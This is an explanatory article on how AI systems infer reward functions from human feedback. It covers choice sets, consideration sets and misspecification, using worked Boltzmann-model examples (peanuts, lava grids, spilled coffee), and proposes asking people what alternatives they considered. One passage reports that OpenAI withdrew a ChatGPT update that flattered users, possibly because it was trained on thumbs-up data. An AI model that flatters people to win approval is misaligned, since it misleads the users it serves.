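# Asking people what else they considered, as a way to interpret their feedback to AI systems

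## Why a choice cannot be read without its alternatives

*Feedback* here means anything a person does that an AI system uses to learn what the person wants, such as picking the better of two answers, pushing a robot arm onto a different path, showing it how to do a task, or clicking a thumbs-down. The *overseer* is the person whose feedback trains, corrects or supervises the system. How to interpret feedback depends on the options the overseer had in mind. The feedback seldom shows those options, and asking the overseer is one way to learn them.

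*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with a shopper buying peanuts. The supermarket stocks two packs, an expensive one with flashy packaging and a cheap, dull one that holds more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that watches the purchase and assumes the shopper saw both packs infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts. The purchase alone cannot correct this mistake, because a shopper who really did like flashy packaging would have bought the same pack.

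The robot is trying to infer a *reward function*, a rule that scores behaviour by how much the person wants it. Three sets of options matter for that inference. The *choice set* contains everything the person could in fact have chosen, here both packs. The *consideration set* is the part of it that the person noticed and weighed, here the flashy pack alone. The *assumed set* contains the options the system believes the person was choosing among, and the robot's assumed set held both packs. Freedman and colleagues call a mismatch between the assumed set and the options the person really chose among *choice-set misspecification*. (They use "choice set" more loosely, so that a pack the shopper never saw simply falls outside it. Keeping noticing apart from availability is worth the extra term, since an option that someone overlooked and an option that someone could not have call for different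 remedies.)

### From a choice to a belief

The usual way to turn people's actions into evidence about rewards comes from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020). The paper proposes treating every kind of feedback as a choice from an often unstated set of options, in which the person approximately maximises their reward function. A reward function scores robot behaviour and cannot directly score a sentence or the press of a button, so a "grounding function" translates each option into behaviour. For example, switching a robot off translates into whatever the robot did up to that moment followed by standing still, while leaving it alone translates into the path it was about to take. Robotics researchers still use this approach. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models all its feedback as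 reward-rational choice.

The probability that a person picks option $c$ is then

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta \, r(c'))}$$

Here $r$ is a candidate reward function, $C$ is the set of options, and $r(c)$ is the reward of the behaviour that option $c$ translates into. The numerator grows with the reward of the option the person picked. The denominator adds up the same quantity for every option in $C$, so that the probabilities sum to 1. $\beta$ describes how reliably the person picks better options. They choose at random when $\beta = 0$ and almost always choose the best option when $\beta$ is large. This is the *Boltzmann-rational model*. Economists who study consumer and travel choices call the same expression the logit model.

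To learn from a choice, the system multiplies its prior belief in each candidate reward function by the probability of the choice under that function, then rescales the beliefs so that they sum to 1. The unchosen options enter only through the denominator of the choice probability, so a wrong assumption about them distorts the updated beliefs through that term.

We consider two hypotheses about the shopper, which start out equally likely, and set $\beta = 2$. Under "likes flashy packs", the flashy pack has reward 1 and the dull pack has reward 0. Under "likes value", these rewards are reversed.

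Suppose first that the shopper considered both packs. If they like flashy packs, they buy the flashy one with probability $e^2/(e^2 + e^0) = 7.39/8.39 = 0.88$. If they like value, they buy the flashy one with probability $1/8.39 = 0.12$. The purchase therefore raises the probability that the shopper likes flashy packs from 0.50 to 0.88.

Now suppose that the shopper saw only the flashy pack. The denominator then has a single term, equal to the numerator, so both hypotheses give the purchase a probability of 1 and the belief stays at 0.50. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, prove that a robot learning from demonstrations likewise learns nothing if it assumes that the demonstration was the person's only option.

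The mistake gets worse when the robot has more confidence in the shopper. At $\beta = 5$, a robot that wrongly assumes the shopper considered two options reaches a belief of 0.99, while the correct belief is still 0.50. More data doesn't correct the mistake either. After three flashy purchases in a row at $\beta = 2$, the mistaken robot's belief reaches 0.998, but if the shopper overlooked the dull pack every time, the correct belief is still 0.50.

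Economists encountered this problem before reward learning existed. The classical theory of revealed preference infers that someone prefers x to y if they choose x when y is available. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, object that this inference works only if the person considered y. Someone who reads only the first page of search results picks the best item on that page, even if they would prefer one on the second. Without any restriction on what people may have overlooked, any pattern of choices is compatible with any preference, because the person may have ignored everything except what they chose. Guevara (2026), in *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set*, describes the consideration set, meaning the options a person considered, as hidden from the researcher and warns that wrong assumptions about it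 can bias the estimates. A system could in principle allow for every possible consideration set, but $n$ options have $2^n$ subsets, which is 1,024 for ten options and more than a million for twenty.

For some purposes, a system that predicts behaviour well does not need to know what people considered. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026) shows that an economist can work out how a price change affects consumers' welfare without knowing what they considered, provided that what they consider stays stable. This works because, for every model (within a certain class) in which shoppers overlook some products, there is another that predicts the same purchases but in which shoppers consider everything and rank the overlooked products below the rest. But a robot that will do the shopping needs to know which model is right, because a shopper who never saw a product might be delighted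 with it, and the robot cannot learn from purchases alone whether the shopper overlooked the product or ranked it last.

### Where the system can see the options

The risk of this error depends on the kind of feedback. It is lowest for comparisons, in which the system shows a person two options and the person picks one. The system chose the pair, so it knows the choice set, although the person may not read both answers. However, a single comparison carries little information. When rewards are weighted sums of features, it rules out only half of the candidate reward functions.

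A demonstration carries much more information than a comparison because it is interpreted as a choice among many more alternatives. Jeon and colleagues treat someone who shows a robot how to do a task as choosing among all the trajectories (paths through the task) that the person could have shown. Larian and colleagues compared types of feedback in simulation with a budget of five items each, and demonstrations narrowed down the reward function the most, since each one imposes many constraints where a comparison imposes one. (With unlimited feedback, the order reversed and comparisons did best.) But nobody saw the demonstrator reject the other trajectories. If the demonstrator never thought of most of them, the corresponding constraints are fictitious, and the efficiency of demonstrations depends to that extent on assuming a choice that the person never made.

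Researchers can make different assumptions about a person's alternatives, even for the same correction. When someone pushes a moving robot arm aside, Jeon and colleagues assume the person chose from every push they could have made, while Larian and colleagues assume they chose only between the corrected path and the robot's original one. The second assumption seems safer, because a person who intervenes has presumably noticed what the robot was doing, but the robot learns less from the same push.

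A physical correction can have several explanations. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) gives the example of a person who drags a robot arm away from a laptop. The drag also moves the arm further from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, so a learner can fit the correction perfectly while learning the wrong reason for it. If the learner knew that the person had considered and rejected a shorter drag that cleared the laptop but stayed near the table edge, avoiding the edge would become a much more likely explanation.

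What people say also has alternatives. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by never moving. Jeon and colleagues point out that someone who wanted the robot to do nothing would have said so, and the robot can draw that conclusion only by considering sentences the person did not say. Even someone who presses an off switch has chosen from more than the two options it seems to offer, since they could have pushed the robot or spoken to it but preferred to stop it altogether.

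A thumbs-down looks like a choice between two visible buttons, but the buttons are the wrong place to look. People reward and punish according to how a system performs relative to what they expected, so Jeon and colleagues translate a punishment into the behaviour the person expected instead. The system may never have observed that behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in training a version of ChatGPT, on the grounds that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". That is probably right, and it leaves open what would have gone right. (OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered users, and suspects that the new signal played a part.)

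Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give some idea of how much a bare complaint leaves out. They had a language model plant errors in good answers to hard questions, then asked other models to repair the answers using feedback of varying detail. A small model fixed 49% of the errors with no feedback and 60% when told only that the answer was wrong. Naming the problem raised this to 66%, and explaining the fix raised it to 81%. The bare complaint therefore gave about a third of the improvement that explaining the fix did. A model wrote the feedback, so the exact figures may not hold for real users.

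The last case is a reward function that an engineer writes by hand. Jeon and colleagues treat this as a choice too, made from all the reward functions the engineer might have written and with the training environment in mind, so it may not be a complete statement of what the engineer wants. An engineer who included no penalty for breaking vases may have decided that the robot did not need one, or may never have considered it because the training environment contained no vases.

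### Three reasons an option goes unchosen

In the vase example, as in the peanuts example, an option goes unchosen and the system has to guess why. The person may have rejected it, not noticed it, or been unable to choose it.

A *rejected alternative* is an option that the person considered and turned down. If the shopper picked up the dull pack, looked at it and put it back, the purchase is evidence against dull packs, and the jump to 0.88 is correct.

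An *unconsidered alternative* is an option that was available but that the person never weighed, so its absence from the basket is not evidence about its value. Masatlioglu and colleagues note that a firm with an unpopular product needs different strategies depending on whether customers dislike it or have never noticed it. Similarly, a household robot should stop suggesting the dull pack if the shopper rejected it, but if the shopper overlooked it, suggesting it may be the most useful thing the robot can do.

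Sometimes, though, people don't choose an option because it was out of reach, and it may be exactly what they wanted. Jonnavittula and Losey describe someone who uses a joystick to teach an assistive robot arm to carry a cup of coffee upright. The arm has many joints, the user is not skilled with the controls, and their best attempt spills three-quarters of the coffee. A robot that assumes the user could have demonstrated anything, including a perfectly steady cup, infers that the user likes spilling coffee. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* recounts an older example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a fasting person and a starving person may be in the same nutritional state, but only the fasting person has chosen not to eat.

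The way people give feedback can also prevent them from expressing a preference. Someone who wants the robot to keep a cup away from a laptop cannot show this by pushing the arm, because moving the arm leaves the distance between them unchanged. Ngui and colleagues therefore let people rearrange the objects while the robot's motion stays fixed. In one simulated test, a cup stood next to a laptop and only the laptop mattered. None of their models learned this from corrections to the arm, but one did when the feedback moved the laptop. The researchers generated the feedback themselves, so it is still unknown whether ordinary users would make such informative edits.

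An observer who sees only the final choice cannot tell whether the person rejected another option, overlooked it or was unable to choose it, but the person often can. Asking "What else did you consider?" can identify the options they rejected, which belong in the set the choice is compared against. Asking "What about this one?" can show whether they overlooked a particular option. Asking "Why not that one?" can show why they didn't choose it. For example, a shopper might dislike dull packaging, or the product might have been on a shelf too high to reach.

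## What is learned when the assumed alternatives are wrong

A robot that doesn't ask what else a person could have done has to assume an answer. Freedman and colleagues found in simulation that some wrong assumptions about these alternatives do no harm on average, while others lead the robot to infer the opposite of what the person wants. Jonnavittula and Losey studied the same problem for people who struggle to control an assistive robot arm, and their advice looks like the opposite of Freedman and colleagues'.

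### Five kinds of mistake

Some mistakes in the assumed set of alternatives are easy to detect. If the person does something the set rules out, the robot can detect the mismatch, and Freedman and colleagues suggest that it fall back on a safe default. They concentrate on the mistakes that stay hidden because the person's action is in the assumed set.

They classify these mistakes by whether the assumed set is smaller than the person's real set, larger than it, or merely overlaps with it, and by whether the person had access to the best option in either set. This gives five classes. (A sixth is impossible, because an assumed set that lies inside the person's set cannot contain an option the person lacked.)

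They tested each class in four 20-by-20 grids, where a robot travels from the top left corner towards a goal at the bottom right. Some squares contain lava. The reward function combines a weight on lava, a weight on each step and a reward of 2 for the goal. The robot is given the goal reward and has to learn the other two weights from one demonstration.

For each class and grid, Freedman and colleagues drew six random pairs of sets, for a total of 24 cases per class. Each pair had one set for a simulated person and one for the robot to assume. Every path in these sets was optimal under at least one candidate reward function. The simulated person demonstrated the best path in their own set. One robot interpreted the demonstration using the person's real set, and another used the wrong set.

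*Regret* is how much less reward the misinformed robot gets than the correctly informed one. It can be negative, because the correctly informed robot has also seen only one demonstration, and a wrong assumption sometimes brings a robot's belief closer to the truth by luck. Freedman and colleagues also compared the entropy of the two robots' beliefs, which measures how spread out a belief is. A misinformed robot is overconfident if its belief has lower entropy than the correctly informed robot's.

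| Class | Assumed set, compared with the person's | Person had the best option? | Mean regret | Typical effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | smaller | yes | 0.04 | too confident |
| A2 | larger | yes | −0.04 | not confident enough |
| A3 | overlapping | yes | −0.001 | too confident |
| B2 | larger | no | 0.23 | not confident enough |
| B3 | overlapping | no | 2.06 | no clear direction |

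The median regret was zero in every class, so the wrong set usually made no difference to how well the robot did. The means differ because of rare, very large losses. In class B3 the average regret was 2.06, about as large as the reward for reaching the goal, and the worst case was 24.7. That single case accounts for half of the class's total regret, so other random draws could easily have produced a much higher or lower average. Regret never exceeded 1.7 in A3 and B2, the other two classes for which Freedman and colleagues report a maximum.

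### How a robot learns the opposite of the truth

Freedman and colleagues use an example to show how a B3 failure happens. A simulated person dislikes both lava and long journeys but has only two paths to choose from, both terrible. The person demonstrates the path that touches slightly less lava.

The robot's assumed set leaves out the path that the person rejected. It contains the demonstrated path and several others that are shorter and touch less lava, but the person had none of these others available. The robot calculates how probable the demonstration would be under each candidate reward function. The true reward function penalizes lava and long journeys, which makes the demonstration the worst path in the set and so very improbable, whereas a function that rewards both makes it the best. The robot therefore concludes that the person wants as much lava and as long a journey as possible.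 This belief gives it reason to stay in the lava, which may be why the losses get so large.

This complete reversal can happen only if the demonstration is the worst option in the assumed set, which among the five classes is possible only in B3. In A3, the demonstration is the best option in both sets. In B2, the assumed set contains every option the person had, including those they rejected, so the demonstration is still better than some of the options. When Freedman and colleagues gave the robot a B2 set in the same example, it correctly inferred that the person disliked lava and was wrong only about the length of the journey.

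B2 mistakes can still cause high regret, as a fifth grid shows. The simulated person considers only paths that end at the goal, because people tend to hear "goal" as "the place where you stop". The robot treats the goal as one feature among several, and its assumed set includes a path that avoids the lava without ending at the goal. The person never thinks of that path and demonstrates a long one that crosses lava. The robot assumes that they considered the lava-free path and rejected it. Misreading this single alternative leaves the robot with a badly wrong belief and a regret of 0.666, a third of what the goal is worth.

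### When errors cancel

The regrets for A1 and A2 in the table are equal and opposite. Freedman and colleagues prove that this holds for any two sets, X and Y, from which the person would give the same feedback. If the person has X and the robot assumes Y, the regret is the reward a robot earns by assuming X minus the reward it earns by assuming Y. If the person has Y and the robot assumes X, the subtraction is reversed, so the regret has the same size and the opposite sign. When both mistakes are equally likely, the average regret is zero.

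This theorem is less reassuring than it seems. It requires the person to give the same feedback whichever set of options they have. That rules out the B classes, where the person would have done something better if they could. It also requires mistakes about the set to be equally likely in both directions. Robots that learn from demonstrations traditionally assume that people could have shown any feasible path, so they mostly err by assuming too many options.

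Freedman and colleagues nevertheless suggest erring towards a large assumed set, because it is more likely to contain every option the person had. This makes class B3 less likely and class A2, where they say misspecification tends to help, more likely. The argument from A2 is weak, because the average benefit there was 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.49 across 24 cases, which is indistinguishable from no benefit. Avoiding B3 is a better reason, but when the person lacks the best option, enlarging the set only turns a B3 mistake into a B2 mistake.

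### When people cannot show what they want

Jonnavittula and Losey are concerned with people like their joystick user, whose best attempt at carrying the coffee upright still spills three-quarters of it. They compare overestimating and underestimating what a user can do, assuming the user is perfectly reliable and always demonstrates the best path available to them (an infinite $\beta$ in the Boltzmann model). Overestimating makes the robot overconfident, and in the worst case certain of the wrong reward function, while underestimating leaves it too uncertain, and at worst it learns nothing. Jonnavittula and Losey prefer to risk underestimating, since an uncertain robot does less harm than one that is certain and wrong.

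One might hope to avoid both errors by waiting for the user to reveal their choice set through many demonstrations. This fails because people who are teaching don't go out of their way to show their bad options. Suppose the user can either tilt the cup or flip it over completely, with rewards of 1 and 0, and that $\beta = 5$. The probability of flipping the cup in any one demonstration is $1/(1 + e^5)$, or about 0.7%. After 50 demonstrations, the probability that the robot has seen it even once is

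$$1 - \left(\frac{e^5}{1 + e^5}\right)^{50} \approx 0.29$$

Jonnavittula and Losey prove that adding options can only lower the probability of seeing the worst one. Waiting does work with careless teachers, since the same calculation gives 99.8% at $\beta = 2$. The best teachers therefore reveal the least about what else they could have done.

Their alternative is to generate the missing options from the demonstration itself. The robot starts with an assumed set that contains only the user's demonstrations, then adds paths that the user could probably have produced with less skill or effort. It makes these in three ways. *Noisy* alternatives deform the demonstrated path slightly, as if the user had nudged the joystick the wrong way. *Sparse* alternatives come close to the same path with less joystick input. *Consistent* alternatives come close to it while changing the input as little as possible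 from moment to moment. To find a sparse alternative, for example, the robot solves

$$U^* = \arg\min_U \; \lVert \xi - g(U) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert U \rVert_1^2$$

where $\xi$ is the demonstrated path, $U$ is a sequence of joystick commands and $g(U)$ is the path those commands produce. The first term penalises departures from the demonstration and the second penalises effort, with $\lambda$ setting the balance between them. The robot then updates its beliefs in the usual way. In the coffee task, the generated paths spill even more than the user did. Next to them, the user's poor demonstration looks like an attempt to keep the cup upright, and the robot can go on to carry the coffee better than its teacher could.

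Jonnavittula and Losey tested this on ten students, who used a two-axis joystick to control an arm with seven joints. Each task was designed to make good teaching difficult. In one, participants had to drop rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle. The arm had to rotate to get past it, but the joystick controlled only the gripper's position. In another, they had to stack a marker while the researchers added noise to the arm's motion. In the coffee task, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup. After three to five demonstrations per task, the robot that generated its own alternatives estimated the true reward function more accurately, and behaved with lower regret, than one that assumed people could demonstrate anything. It also outperformed a robot that used only the noisy alternatives. Participants rated it higher too, and the differences in ratings were statistically significant.

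The study tested only ten students, none of whom was a disabled user of assistive robots. The design also favoured the method, because the researchers made sure that nobody could demonstrate what they wanted. The study therefore shows that assuming limited ability helps when people's ability is limited. It did not include a task in which people could do exactly what they intended, where the same assumption might make the robot ignore good evidence.

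### Large sets or small ones

The two papers seem to contradict each other on two points. Freedman and colleagues advise assuming a large set, while Jonnavittula and Losey advise assuming a small one. Freedman and colleagues also found that assuming too large a set tends to make a robot underconfident, while Jonnavittula and Losey prove that it makes a robot overconfident. Different definitions of confidence don't explain this, since both papers measure confidence by entropy and compare it with that of a robot that knows the person's real set.

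Whether a larger assumed set makes the robot more certain depends partly on $\beta$. Jonnavittula and Losey's proof assumes a perfectly reliable person, so each reward function gives the demonstration a probability of either 1 or 0. Adding options to the assumed set can then only eliminate reward functions, which leaves the robot more certain. Freedman and colleagues gave their robots a finite $\beta$. In that case, a larger set lowers the probability of the demonstration under *every* reward function. The robot's belief depends on which of those probabilities falls most, so its confidence can rise or fall.

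That can't be the whole answer, because Jonnavittula and Losey also ran simulations with finite values of $\beta$. They gave simulated people handicaps such as a limited view of the lava or slow reactions, and the robots that overestimated these people were still overconfident. Whether the person had access to the best option doesn't explain the conflicting results either. People in these simulations often lacked it, which corresponds to class B2, where Freedman and colleagues found underconfidence.

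The coffee example suggests another factor that may matter. Suppose the user can spill 75% or 100% of the coffee, and demonstrates spilling 75%. The robot considers two equally likely hypotheses, that the user wants coffee kept in the cup (the reward is the fraction kept) or wants it spilled (the reward is the fraction spilled). With $\beta = 5$ throughout, the robot's belief depends on the set of alternatives it assumes, as follows.

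| Spills the robot assumes were possible | Belief that the user wants the coffee kept in |
|---|---|
| 75%, 100% (the real set) | 0.78 |
| 75% only | 0.50 |
| 75%, 76%, 100% | 0.71 |
| 50%, 75%, 100% | 0.50 |
| 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% | 0.08 |
| 50%, 75% | 0.22 |
| 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% | 0.02 |

The robot becomes underconfident if it adds a 50% spill to the real set, as Freedman and colleagues found, but overconfident and wrong if it adds the full range, as Jonnavittula and Losey found. Both happen at the same finite $\beta$ and in the same class, B2. As the robot adds better and better options, its belief moves from the truth towards the opposite, and it must pass through complete uncertainty on the way.

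Adding an option almost identical to the demonstration, a 76% spill, lowers the belief to 0.71 even though the demonstration is still the best option. *LESS is More* (2020) describes this side effect of the Boltzmann model. If one path goes left and an equally good one goes right, the model predicts that a person goes left half the time. With two more paths on the right that closely resemble the existing one, the prediction for left drops to a quarter. Near-copies of a demonstration likewise reduce its probability, mostly under the reward functions that favour it.

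So the disagreement about confidence may depend on which options the larger set adds. Freedman and colleagues drew random sets of paths that were each optimal for somebody, while the robots that overestimated people's options in Jonnavittula and Losey's simulations assumed that people could provide any demonstration. This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither paper tested it. The papers also differ in their tasks and candidate reward functions, and Freedman and colleagues don't state which $\beta$ they used, so the cause of the disagreement remains uncertain.

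The disagreement about advice is narrower than it looks, because both approaches give the assumed set something that the person's act beats. A large set probably includes whatever the person rejected, which protects against B3, and Jonnavittula and Losey's method generates inferior options directly. A small set without such an option is dangerous. The set in the row with only 50% and 75% is as small as the real one, but it is a B3 mistake and makes the robot fairly sure that the user wants a spill. Jonnavittula and Losey's proofs don't cover this case, because they assume that a small set lies entirely within what the person can do.

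Researchers still disagree about whether to include *better* options that the person may not have had. Economists have studied this question for longer, and their results favour leaving such options out. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020) explain in *A Survey of Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity* that in a logit model, the relative probability of two options doesn't depend on what else is available. A researcher can therefore compare a choice with only some of the real alternatives and still estimate preferences correctly, though less precisely. Adding options that the person didn't have makes the estimates wrong, because the model counts the failure to choose them as evidence of dislike. The error grows with how much the person would have liked the added option.

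Crawford and colleagues simulated 1,000 people who each made ten choices from up to five options. When the researcher assumed that everyone had all five, the estimate of how much people cared about the options' quality was off by 11% if 10% of people were missing one option, and by 57% if 30% had only two. Methods that used subsets of the real options were off by 1.3% at most.

*Correction for Craword, Griffith and Iaria (2021)* (Crawford, Griffith and Iaria, 2022) adds that the subset must be symmetric, meaning that the researcher would have built the same set if the person had chosen any other option in it. The paper's simulations suggest that breaking this rule often does little damage. The sets that Jonnavittula and Losey generate for the coffee robot are not symmetric, because if the user had shown one of the clumsier paths instead, the robot would have surrounded that path with still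 clumsier ones. The method therefore tends to make whatever people do look like a good attempt. That is useful for someone who struggles with the controls, but the economists' guarantee doesn't extend to it.

### Checking the set with the person

No default assumption about a person's alternatives can be right for both an expert and a beginner, since the same spilled coffee means different things depending on who spilled it. Freedman and colleagues propose that the robot look for feedback that seems unrealistic given the set of alternatives it assumes, and then check that set with the person. They planned to develop this idea themselves.

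Later work has taken up parts of the idea. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) comes close to the detection step, though it checks for missing goals rather than the mistaken options that Freedman and colleagues wanted to detect. The robot estimates a separate $\beta$ for each goal it knows about. If the person seems unreliable under all of them, it concludes that it is missing the person's real goal and learns a new one. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) is more theoretical and looks for the exact conditions under which reward inference can tolerate errors in its model of people, such as a wrong choice set.

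Other researchers have continued to generate alternatives. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, train a neural network to score a person's demonstrations and corrections above automatically deformed versions of them. Their robot also asks people to rank paths, but the rankings show what people like, not what else they could have done. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) adds actions that a demonstrator may have intended but didn't show, and has the robot choose those that most simply explain the whole demonstration. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) builds in an assumption about which features a person will attend to in each question.

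None of these methods asks the person to confirm the set of alternatives. The underlying problem has carried over to chatbots. In 2024, Freedman still listed wrong assumptions about choice sets among the open problems in learning from human feedback, according to CHAI's notice of a talk at Stanford, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback and Active Teacher Selection (RLHF and ATS)* (2024).

In the coffee example, a robot that assumes the full range of spills has a belief of 0.08 that the user wants the coffee kept in the cup. A single question, "Could you have spilled less?", would be enough to check that assumption. If the user says no, the robot can drop the three better options, and its belief rises to 0.78. If the user says yes, the assumption was correct and the belief stays at 0.08.

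## Asking which options were considered and rejected

A robot that doesn't know whether the peanut shopper saw the dull pack can average over the possibilities. If $P(S)$ is the probability that the person considered the set of options $S$, the robot's belief in a reward function $r$ after seeing the choice $c$ is

$$P(r \mid c) \propto P(r) \sum_{S} P(S) \, P(c \mid r, S)$$

where $\propto$ means that the robot rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Each term in the sum applies the Boltzmann-rational model to one possible consideration set.

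Suppose the shopper was certain to see the flashy pack and had a 50% chance of seeing the dull one, with $\beta = 2$ as before. A shopper who likes flashy packs buys the flashy one with probability $0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.94$. A shopper who likes value buys it with probability $0.5 \times 0.12 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.56$. The purchase therefore raises the probability that the shopper likes flashy packs from 0.50 to $0.94/(0.94 + 0.56) = 0.63$. This is closer to 0.50 than to 0.88 because the purchase is also evidence about what the shopper saw. Shoppers are more likely to buy the flashy pack when it is the only one they saw, so the purchase lowers the probability that this shopper saw the dull pack from a half to a third.

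If the robot asks what the shopper considered and gets the answer $a$, the sum gains one more factor:

$$P(r \mid c, a) \propto P(r) \sum_{S} P(S) \, P(c \mid r, S) \, P(a \mid S)$$

$P(a \mid S)$ is the probability that someone who considered $S$ would give answer $a$. If answers are always accurate, it is 1 for the set the person reports and 0 for every other set, so the sum reduces to one term. With twenty products on the shelf, one complete and accurate answer removes the need to average over more than half a million possible sets. In the peanut example, the belief becomes 0.88 if the person answers "I saw it" and 0.50 if they answer "I did not".

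The extra factor allows for people's mistakes. The table shows what happens if some shoppers who saw the dull pack say they didn't, or some who didn't see it say they did.

| Errors in the answers | Belief in "likes flashy" after "I saw it" | After "I did not" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 20% of those who saw it deny it | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| 10% of those who missed it claim they saw it | 0.82 | 0.50 |
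| both | 0.80 | 0.54 |

False claims to have seen the dull pack do more damage here than false denials, even when they occur at half the rate. Two-thirds of the people who buy the flashy pack never saw the dull one, so a small tendency to say yes produces many false answers. In the last row, a fifth of the people who say "I saw it" are wrong.

### Open and prompted questions

People answer "What else did you consider?" by recalling options and "Did you see this one?" by recognising one. Marketing researchers have used both kinds of question for decades. For example, *Statistical properties of consideration sets* (Carson and Louviere, 2014) describes a survey in which buyers of new economy cars were asked to name up to six other cars they had "seriously considered buying".

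Asking people to recall the options they considered gets different answers from asking them to recognize those options. *Measuring Consideration Sets through Recall or Recognition* (Nordfält, Hjalmarsson and colleagues, 2004) compared the two methods in a study of 670 households. Recognition produced larger sets of considered brands, although some strong brands appeared more often in recall. The method also affected what the researchers inferred about preferences, since households appeared more sensitive to price and less loyal to brands when the sets came from recognition.

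Larger sets aren't necessarily more accurate. People may recognise options they considered but would have forgotten to mention, which would make recognition better than recall. Or they may say yes to familiar brands they never considered, which would introduce the most damaging kind of false claim in the table.

An open question has the advantage that its answer can include options missing from the system's assumed set. In the lava example, the robot could not have asked "Did you consider this path?" about the rejected path, because its assumed set left that path out, but the person could have mentioned it. A prompted question is more useful when the system already has a short list and needs to settle one doubtful case, like the dull pack.

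### A test from language understanding

If someone says "Alice ate some of the cookies", listeners usually conclude that she didn't eat all of them, because the speaker could have said "all". Linguists call this a *scalar implicature*. This inference depends on which other words the listener thinks the speaker could have used. In *Determining the alternatives for scalar implicature*, Peloquin and Frank (2016) tried to identify those words by asking people.

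They used a model in which a speaker picks a word $u$ from a set $U$ to convey a meaning $m$. Leaving out a term for the effort of using each word, the probability of a word is

$$P(u \mid m, U) = \frac{\exp(\alpha \log L(m \mid u))}{\sum_{u' \in U} \exp(\alpha \log L(m \mid u'))}$$

$L(m \mid u)$ is the probability that a listener who takes words literally would assign to $m$ after hearing $u$. This is the Boltzmann-rational model again, with $\alpha$ in place of $\beta$ and successful communication as the reward. The listener then infers the meaning from the word, just as the robot infers the reward function from the purchase.

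Peloquin and Frank applied this to restaurant reviews, where the meaning was a rating from one to five stars. Thirty people saw sentences in which a reviewer described the food with a word such as "liked" or "loved". For each of ten words, they gave three alternatives in answer to the question "If they'd felt differently about the food, what other words could ..." Other participants judged which star ratings each word could literally describe, and another 84 people guessed the rating behind each word. The researchers then checked how well the model predicted those guesses with different sets of alternatives.

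With the two words from standard theory, such as "liked" and "loved", the model's predictions correlated with people's guesses at 0.54. Adding a generic negative word, which the researchers supplied, raised this to 0.68. Replacing that word with the two alternatives participants had named most often raised it to 0.85, and adding a neutral word from their answers raised it to 0.88. These figures come from the 41 listeners who judged only the standard words. For the other 43, who judged twice as many words, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.91.

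A made-up example shows why the missing words matter. Suppose a literal listener gives two stars a probability of 0.10 after hearing "liked" and 0.02 after hearing "loved", with $\alpha = 1$. If these are the only words available, the model predicts that a two-star reviewer says "liked" 83% of the time, because it is less misleading than "loved". "Liked" then seems like a word an unhappy customer might well use. If "disliked" is also available, with a probability of 0.45, the figure drops to 18%.

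The improvement is large, but some of it came from the generic negative word rather than from asking. The researchers also didn't try adding the same number of unrelated words, which would have separated the benefit of good alternatives from the benefit of having more alternatives.

The alternatives came from other people, which is the more important limit for a system meant to interpret one person's feedback. The reviewer was imaginary, so nobody could ask what the reviewer had considered or check what they meant. The study therefore supports collecting typical alternatives from a panel and reusing them for everyone, which takes much less work than questioning each person. A panel of shoppers could tell the robot that people often notice dull packs, but not whether this particular shopper noticed them.

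### What people leave off their lists

Choice modellers have asked people about their consideration sets, usually to use the answers in place of the full range of products. Carson and Louviere argue that this biases the results because people tend not to report options they were unlikely to choose. In their example, someone walks around an appliance store, dismisses the expensive ovens for aspiring chefs and the basic ones for small flats, and then asks the salesman about four others. The rejected ovens are evidence about what the shopper wants, but they aren't among the four.

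Carson and Louviere calculated how estimates of people's preferences would change if people omitted unlikely options. In one simulation, 200 people chose among 25 products that differed in three features. The researchers estimated how much people cared about each feature, first from all 25 products and then from only the products whose value to the person passed a threshold. When about seven products per person passed, the estimated weights were 25% to 37% too small. When about four passed, they were 39% to 51% too small.

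The weights shrink because a product with poor features gets onto the list only if the person likes it for some other reason. The products on the list are therefore close in value, and the features seem to matter less than they do. A robot using the Boltzmann-rational model would conclude that the person was fairly indifferent or chose carelessly.

If every weight shrank by the same proportion, the robot would still get the trade-offs between features right. Carson and Louviere say the weights shrink roughly proportionally in their simplest simulation, though the ratio of the first two rose from 1.4 to 1.8. When they let the value of a feature rise or fall along a curve, one of the ratios grew by about half. They also warn that a biased model can predict new choices well while people keep screening options the same way, then fail when the situation changes. Checking the robot's predictions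 against the shopper's next few purchases might therefore not expose the problem.

Crawford and colleagues' guarantee for subsets of the real options doesn't cover a list of serious contenders, because the person picked those options by how much they liked them. Carson and Louviere advise researchers who want a smaller set to take the chosen option and add a random sample of the others that were available. That works for the ovens, which the shopper saw, but it would not work for peanuts that the shopper never noticed, because the model would treat them as rejected.

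The update rule can correct for selective reporting if the system knows how people choose what to report. The probability of an answer then has to depend on the person's tastes as well as on what they considered. Suppose that, among shoppers who saw the dull pack, 90% of those who like value mention it, but only 40% of those who like flashy packs do, because they never seriously considered buying it. The belief in "likes flashy" should then be 0.77 if the shopper mentions the dull pack and 0.60 if they don't. A robot that assumes shoppers mention every pack they saw would instead arrive at 0.88 and 0.50.

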